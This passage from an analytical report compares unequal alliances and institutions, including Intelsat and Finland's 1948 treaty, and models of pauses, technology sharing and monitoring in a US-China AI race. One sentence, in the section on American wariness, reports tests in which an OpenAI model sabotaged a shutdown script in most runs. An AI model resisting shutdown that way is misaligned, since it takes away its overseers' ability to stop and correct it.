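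Morrow tested this idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, of which 76 were unequal. He divided each alliance into five-year periods and looked at what made it more likely to end. The unequal alliances lasted longer on average in both the nineteenth and the twentieth centuries. Miyaoka, in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, quotes Morrow's explanation that a base in a weak country stays just as useful whether that country's army grows or shrinks, so the trade can continue unchanged. When one of two equal allies grows stronger or weaker, they have to divide the benefits again.

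Later results are mixed. Scott Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) covers 207 alliances and supports key parts of Morrow's model. But according to Leeds and Savun's *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), Bennett did not confirm that unequal alliances last longer.

Allies may part once their alliance has served its purpose, so how long an alliance lasts is a poor measure of its reliability. Leeds and Savun therefore studied how 304 alliances between pairs of states ended. Members broke 105 of them and renegotiated 75. Other things being equal, the risk of a violation at any given time was 59 per cent lower when a major power had allied with a minor one. If equal allies had a 10 per cent chance of breaking their agreement each year, about 35 per cent of their alliances would survive ten years, compared with about 66 per cent of unequal ones.

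The risk of an alliance ending early still rose by 88 per cent once either ally's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent since the signing. That figure covers equal and unequal alliances together, so it doesn't show whether Morrow was right that a weak ally's growth matters less.

Japan fits his model only partly. Miyaoka points out that Japan has taken on much more of the common defence since the 1970s, so a weak ally can contribute security as well as autonomy. Yet the area of the American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. One reason may be that the bases also protect Japan, since an attacker would probably have to fight American troops.

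A long alliance isn't always a willing one. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops crushed its uprising, and Hungary remained a member until the pact ended in 1991. Comparing alliances only by how long they lasted would show little difference between Hungary's membership and Japan's alliance with the United States.

### Can a strong state tie its own hands?

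John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state can often do better by limiting itself. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it will have later. It can dominate weaker states, leave them alone, or offer them a settlement whose rules it must also follow. Weaker states accept such a settlement because it gives them less reason to fear that the strong state will dominate or abandon them. The strong state spends less on coercion and gets an order that may still favour it after its lead has shrunk.

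Suppose a dominant state expects ten strong years followed by ten weaker ones. Coercion would bring it a net 5 a year while it is strong and 3 a year afterwards. A settlement would bring it 6 a year throughout. Over the twenty years, the settlement is worth 120 and coercion 80.

Ikenberry's best example is the order that the United States built after 1945. He thinks democracies are better at this kind of restraint because allies can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby it. Turney (2017) likewise expects powerful states to build deeper institutions with weak allies than with equal ones. But Leeds and Savun found that alliances requiring close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in a violation. They had no clear explanation for this.

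Realists such as John Mearsheimer reply that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and do little to constrain a state strong enough to ignore them. In the example, suppose that coercion becomes easier and brings 7 a year during the strong years. The settlement is still worth more over twenty years, by 120 to 100, but a government that cares only about its four-year term gets 28 from coercion and 24 from the settlement. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, breaking a central promise of the monetary system that the United States had largely designed, and other countries couldn't stop him.

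The United States has recently put much more strain on its allies. At NATO's 2025 summit, they largely gave in to President Trump's demands for higher military spending, according to WTOP News' *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026). Trump also threatened to seize Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. In April 2026, he said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance because it had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

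Spain had refused to let American forces use its bases or airspace for the war against Iran. The Pentagon announced that it would withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany and review the rest of its forces in Europe (Council on Foreign Relations, *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO*). At the Ankara summit in July, Trump ordered a halt to trade with Spain, then recommitted to NATO's mutual defence promise within hours (The Straits Times, *NATO weathers another Trump storm but braces for more after Ankara summit*, 2026).

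Charles Kupchan, a former White House adviser, still expects NATO to survive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, he argues that both sides gain from the alliance and that Europe will need a decade or more to fill the gaps in its own forces. This dependence seems to explain better than American self-restraint why the allies stayed. A 2023 law gives Ikenberry's argument some support, because it requires a president to get the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or a new law, before leaving NATO. But it doesn't stop a president from withdrawing troops or casting doubt on whether they would fight.

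### Votes that match power

A strong state is more likely to stay in an institution that others can't turn against it. The veto protects the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in this way. Smaller countries objected to the veto when they negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could defeat the veto only by destroying the Charter, and tore up a copy. The US Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, then approved the Charter by 89 to 2.

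None of the five permanent members has left the UN, but the Security Council can do little to restrain them. In February 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. The list of permanent members has also become outdated. India and Japan have sought permanent seats for decades, but any of the five can block the necessary amendment to the UN Charter.

Weighted votes can adjust more easily. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on a quota that roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. In the 1970s, as the American share was falling towards 20 per cent, members preserved the American veto by raising the majority needed to amend the Fund's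 rules from 80 to 85 per cent.

The IMF has been slower to give China more influence. In 2010 members agreed to raise China's share of the votes from under 4 per cent to about 6 per cent, still far below its share of the world economy. The US Congress didn't approve the change until December 2015. By then China had led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds more than a quarter of the votes and can block major decisions. China stayed in the IMF but depended less on American consent for a larger role in international lending.

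### How Intelsat outgrew American control

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with the United States firmly in charge. The United States was far enough ahead to build the network alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to share because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory. European governments considered a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead.

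Each member's share in the satellite system determined its costs, ownership and votes. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17 per cent in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

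The United States could therefore never be outvoted by the other members, but it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote to make the most important decisions. If a deadlock over certain budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, it needed only another 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent at the start, so with their support the United States could then override European objections on these matters.

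The Europeans accepted these terms in exchange for a promise that all members would negotiate new ones. The talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series published its text as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Estimated telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
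| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50% | At most 40% on the board |
| One vote per state | No | Yes, in an assembly of all members |
| Manager | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |

The United States gave up its majority, as everyone had expected. Forethought explains that all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and accepted less influence later in exchange for control over them. The commitment problem was mild because the state making the promise expected its bargaining position to weaken. If the American lead had been growing, the Europeans would have had less reason to believe that the United States would reopen the terms.

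The United States limited what it shared with Intelsat's other members. They could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded technology for rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. In the 1970s the United States would launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie only if it didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane.

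Intelsat held a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business. Forethought, a research organisation, sees early Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and draws heavily on it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. AGI means AI that matches the most capable humans at almost all economically relevant mental work. But AGI would have far more military importance than communications satellites did. Intelsat's founders were also mostly American allies, while the Soviet Union started its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

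### Finland's bargain with a former enemy

Finland's 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union is closer to an agreement between rivals. The two countries had fought two wars between 1939 and 1944, and Finland had lost about a tenth of its territory. The Soviet government mainly feared that Germany or one of its allies would attack through Finland again. Finland promised to resist such an attack on its own territory, with Soviet help if necessary. Both governments had to agree on that help first, so Soviet troops had no automatic right to enter.

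Finland kept its elections, its market economy and a small army. In 1956 the Soviet Union returned a naval base near Helsinki that it could have held for almost another 40 years. But in 1961, shortly before a presidential election, Moscow demanded military consultations under the treaty, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew. Finnish politicians and newspapers also avoided criticising the Soviet Union. Finland traded autonomy for security, much as in Morrow's model, except that the main threat to its security was its partner.

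Meeting the Soviet Union's security concerns didn't guarantee independence. In 1939 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed treaties that let in Soviet troops, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and a base in 1939, and more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed. By 1948 Stalin had good reason to expect that occupying Finland would bring heavy losses and might push neutral Sweden towards the West. Finland was far weaker than the Soviet Union, but unlike the disarmed states that stronger powers later attacked, it could still do serious damage if the Soviet Union broke a promise.

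Finland and the Soviet Union renewed the treaty three times. It ended in January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Partners against a third party

Most of these institutions did not have to stop rivals from arming against each other. A partner's new missiles usually make a state safer in an alliance against a third party, but a rival's new missiles are the danger under an arms treaty. Allies also tend to break their promises openly, for example by staying out of a war, while a rival may cheat in secret for years.

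Leeds and Savun left out treaties that contained only a promise not to attack, because they thought different causes determine how long such treaties last. Their 59 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for arms control. It should apply better to relations between the United States and its own allies under an AI treaty, since many of those allies already accept American pressure, including pressure not to build nuclear weapons, in return for protection that China neither has nor wants.

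A planned renegotiation like Intelsat's might be more useful to rivals, because a rising state has less reason to leave a treaty if it expects better terms soon. But the United States would be much more reluctant to promise China a larger share of the world's computing power than to promise France a larger share of Intelsat's votes, because computing power, unlike those votes, could help the other state threaten it.

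## How unequal are the United States and China in AI, and why does each distrust a treaty?

A treaty that froze computing power at its 2025 shares would hold China to about a fifth of the American level, far below the 60 per cent that Japan accepted in the 1922 naval treaty. Yet the best Chinese and American models are only months apart. How unequal an AI treaty looked would therefore depend largely on which measure it used.

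### The balance in December 2026

Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. This figure is rough, partly because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

The gap in computing power is wider. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. If both countries doubled their computing power every year, this fivefold gap would put China about 28 months behind.

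Chinese developers have done much better than that. They use their chips efficiently and have rented computing power in other countries. American critics also accuse them of copying. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, which the Western developers forbid.

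The United States also controls which advanced American chips China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip available to China under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

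The two countries are closer in talent. Segal reports that China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its developers can't recall a published model, so a later treaty could restrict only new releases.

China's strongest leverage lies outside AI. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and electronics. When it restricted exports in the spring of 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" these controls. China had only suspended them until November 2026, according to DigiChina's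 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In September, the two governments discussed extending their wider trade truce, and the outcome may depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December.

### Which way is the gap moving?

The current gap is a poor guide to how long a treaty would last, because a shift in power after signing is the larger danger. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new US rule closed off one of China's ways around the chip shortage. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

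It could slow Chinese developers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Segal adds that if AI systems learn to improve themselves quickly, the leading powers could pull further ahead.

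But American control over chips may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect a much shorter one if enforcement stays this weak. Meanwhile, China is trying to replace American chips with its own.

Officials in Washington can hope that export controls will widen the US lead, while officials in Beijing can hope to outlast the controls. Both hopes are reasonable on the evidence, and each gives its side a reason to wait for better terms.

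### Everyone else

The United States and China had about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025. In 2024, the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three, according to Segal. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI.

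Some of these countries still matter a great deal to the chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Others, including India and the Gulf states, hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by becoming strong in data centres, energy or some other part of the industry. Segal doubts that this will work if the best models keep getting more expensive.

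Poorer countries have less to bargain with, but the United States and China both want them as customers and supporters. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times.

### What the two governments have agreed

No treaty limits how the United States or China develops AI. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this a "clear red line" in his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The agreement is only a principle, and neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems to check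 that it is complying.

Sun reports that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. But Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they did not hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years after the one in Geneva.

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details of their scope.

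Bessent's aim resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than an arms limit, because it would restrict what others could obtain without slowing either government. It would not affect both countries equally, because keeping powerful models out of private hands would probably mean restricting open-weight releases, where China is ahead.

Trade negotiators held the first round of AI talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese one calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed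 to use Trump's term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026).

Only the American side has reported the most substantial agreement so far. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", and doesn't mention a military agreement. Even the agreement Bessent described would restrict only how armed forces use AI and wouldn't limit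 how capable the systems become.

### Why China is wary

Chinese experts have mostly welcomed the talks, but with conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to share safety information on equal terms. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into technology-review rules that the United States alone defined. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. China refuses nuclear limits as long as its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so it may well object to any AI limits that would lock in its present position.

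The history of arms control doesn't reassure everyone in Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), former Pentagon official Mark Beall recounts telling a Chinese counterpart how slowly the United States and the Soviet Union learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets.

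China also has an older reason to distrust agreements with stronger powers. After Britain defeated it in the First Opium War, the 1842 Treaty of Nanjing made China give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Further treaties fixed its tariffs and exempted many foreigners from its courts. France, Russia, Japan and the United States won similar privileges, and Britain and the United States kept their legal privileges until 1943. Chinese schools teach these "unequal treaties" as part of a century of national humiliation.

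That memory would make it risky for a Chinese leader to sign terms that looked imposed. Even so, China has joined an unequal treaty before. Its government denounced the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in the 1960s, then joined it in 1992 as one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers.

Export controls are the more immediate grievance. Beall found that his Chinese counterparts complained about them first, then about limits on renting computing power abroad, then about American blacklists of Chinese companies. The Chinese government could see a treaty cap on computing power as one more restriction, which it would now have to agree to. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. If they are right, China has less reason to accept a limit now.

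There are also Chinese arguments for a deal. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States can lead other countries towards effective rules. A treaty would also give China a say in those rules, which it would not have if Washington wrote them with its allies.

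### Why Americans are wary

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign a treaty and then cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the terms, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. They also think China favours limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

Suppose the United States stopped while China, seven months behind, secretly continued. If Washington took four months to notice, its lead would shrink to three months even if it could restart at once.

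They don't believe that inspections could prevent this. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and nothing an inspector could count would differ between the two uses. They also cite the Soviet Union's record of violations, the worst of which was its biological weapons programme. That programme also looked like civilian work from the outside, so the comparison is somewhat persuasive.

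Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal has much the same weakness. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, software and cloud access for as long as possible. To do that, governments would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, as they would under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement has gaps. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and a review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If better enforcement could close these gaps, it could also help verify a treaty.

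*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes Chinese AI rules as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. So the claim that Chinese companies would escape regulation is also too simple. The government clearly can restrain its developers, but it might not do so for the sake of a treaty, because it wrote many of the existing rules to protect its control over information.

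American openness does not make the United States a dependable treaty partner. Its courts might enforce a treaty while it lasted, but presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal without breaking American law. China therefore has more reason to fear that the United States will openly withdraw than that it will secretly cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg take the danger from AI itself seriously. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model that had not been explicitly told to allow a shutdown sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Yet they recommend "going as quickly as possible" because they think only a lead will protect the United States.

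Trump put the same view more briefly when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes that remark and reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their companies' work in September because of the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

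### A deal from strength, or no deal yet

Beall thinks American pressure makes a deal more likely. He says every Chinese counterpart he met complained about the restrictions and then asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". His account suggests that a clear American lead gives China a reason to negotiate, which is the opposite of what the parity thesis predicts.

His evidence is a set of private conversations, and a country under export controls would want talks whether or not it meant to accept limits. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If each side believes the other came to the talks out of weakness, each will expect the other to make the concessions.

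Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would set aside binding limits for now. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two governments would share warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. If a technique made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he says, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer also thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious (Singer 2026, *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*).

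Sheehan's approach does not require parity, because neither country has to make a concession and trust the other to match it. For the same reason, it would do little to encourage precautions that take time. A government that feared losing its lead, or falling further behind, would still have a reason to skip them. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, but he hopes each side would at least stop assuming the worst about the other.

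He also insists that China must not offer safety measures in exchange for chips, because a government that acted on safety only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. Keeping safety and chips separate will be hard, because trade negotiators ran the first round of the dialogue, and Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards export controls once trade negotiators took charge.

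## Do models of an AI race favour a small gap or a large one?

Washington could argue that its export controls make a treaty more likely, because a clear leader can slow down without being overtaken. Beijing could say the same of its effort to build its own chips, because a leader can't ignore a follower that has nearly caught up.

Game theorists' models differ on whether a small gap or a large one is better for a deal. In one, a moderate fear of catastrophe can sustain a pause between equals but not between a leader and a follower. In another, a deal needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In a third, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to cheating. Other models leave the question open, such as *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which starts with two identical countries.

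### A pause between equals

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first.

A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe, and C can be more than 1. The winner's safety level, s, is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.

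Let Δ be the capability gap and σ the uncertainty about the technology. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 50 per cent at parity and 88 per cent at a capability gap of 0.2. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 1 − s, or 0.15, to a state's capability. A follower that is 0.2 behind can therefore raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses.

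Each state pauses only if catastrophe would be bad enough, and how bad it must be depends on what the other state does, so there are four thresholds. In the formulas, B is (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here. The numbers are for the case where the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| A state pauses if C is at least | Formula | At parity | At a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | −0.38 |
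| Follower, if the leader pauses | W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Leader, if the follower races | sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader races | sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 16.38 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so C is 2. At parity, a mutual pause is stable because C is above 1.59. Each state gets 0.50 if both pause, but only 0.45 if it races alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because C is far below 8.86. Equally matched states therefore face a trust dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are neck and neck.

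At a gap of 0.2, the same cost of 2 produces a different result:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Each cell lists the leader's payoff first. The leader does better by pausing, and the follower by racing, no matter what the other does. The leader therefore pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

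The follower gains only 0.09 by racing, while the leader loses 0.37. If the leader could pay the follower something between those amounts to pause, both would be better off. The model does not allow side payments, which is partly why this mutual pause fails.

Parity helps governments pause when they are moderately afraid of catastrophe, but a gap helps when they are very afraid of it. If C is 4, a mutual pause and a race are both stable between equals. At a gap of 0.2, only the mutual pause is stable. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too because C is above its threshold of 3.56.

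The follower's threshold also overstates the danger from a distant follower. At a gap of 0.5 it rises to 4.14, although a racing follower would beat a paused leader only 3 per cent of the time. The threshold stays high because racing in itself does the follower no harm, and causes a catastrophe only if the follower wins. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the risk of catastrophe is about 5.7 per cent at a gap of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent at 0.5, compared with 15 per cent in a race between equals. A leader far enough ahead might reasonably pause alone, even though the follower will keep racing.

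### A deal that needs the right gap

A leader could also offer technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states that decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

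Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would without a deal, which in the example below means racing until one of them wins.

In that example, a state doing research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if they both have it. Winning the race brings 1 a period and losing it costs 4. The result depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

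| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the deal | Breaks it |
| 2 | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal |
| 3 or more | Breaks it | Keeps the deal |

Each side has enough to fear from a race only when the gap is two discoveries. A follower that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader that is three ahead will probably win anyway, and giving away a discovery halves what the leader earns from it.

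Raising the stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 a period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. The follower would give up the race however small the gap, but the leader would no longer fear losing enough to share anything.

The middle range appears only if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for the follower to keep researching however far behind it falls. If they are worth less, a distant follower gives up, so a large gap prevents the race. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents it. The middle range also requires a long race, with frequent discoveries that are each unlikely to be transformative.

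A leader might prefer to pay the follower cash to stop racing, but this lets the gap grow. Suppose the leader has no reason to pay once it is five discoveries ahead, because by then the follower would no longer race. At a gap of four, the follower can see that the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. Knowing this, the leader stops paying at four, which gives the follower a reason to leave the deal at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails before it begins.

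Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower keeps up, so its threat to resume the race stays as strong as before. Cash payments can still work if discoveries come slowly enough for the payments to last a long time, and in some cases they work where sharing fails.

Stafford and Trager also consider what happens if the follower can do research in secret. The deal then fails in some cases where it would otherwise have worked, but survives in others, such as when transformative AI is so far off that secret research isn't worthwhile. If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

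They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example, though the civil nuclear technology it offers in return for restraint seems to have done little to keep members in the treaty.

The follower also gives up much more under this deal than under a mutual pause, because the leader carries on towards transformative AI and the follower accepts that it will lose the race.

### The response window

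Gan's model gives the least favourable result for near-equals. In it, a leader and a follower have both stopped improving their best AI systems but continue safety research. Either could break out by secretly starting to improve its systems again. The response window is the time the other side then has to act before the result is decisive.

If the follower cheats, the window lasts until it reaches the level at which the leader stopped, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The follower begins six months behind, but takes 12 months to catch up because most of its progress comes from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

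catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Catching up takes as long as the original lead if the follower learns nothing from the leader, and about twice as long if diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, where research also accelerates, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

During the pause, each side keeps adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the main example. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a secret programme launched later advances faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two.

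### Why the clock stops at month 18.9

In the same example, each side gets these payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances

Let m be the rate at which monitors would discover a secret programme each month, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other side then restarts, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

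m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

With a 12-month window, this means a 32 per cent chance of discovery. Cheating would then be worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each side's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. The highest rate both will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

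| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring rate needed | Will both pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement can no longer hold. If the cost of monitoring is halved, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. At the original cost, it can hold until month 25.5 if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader.

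These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without data on what governments want. The test of deterrence is also lenient, since monitoring that makes cheating unattractive on average still leaves an attempt with a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start would take a monitoring rate of 0.19, more than three times the rate either side would find worthwhile.

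### What changes when the rivals are more alike

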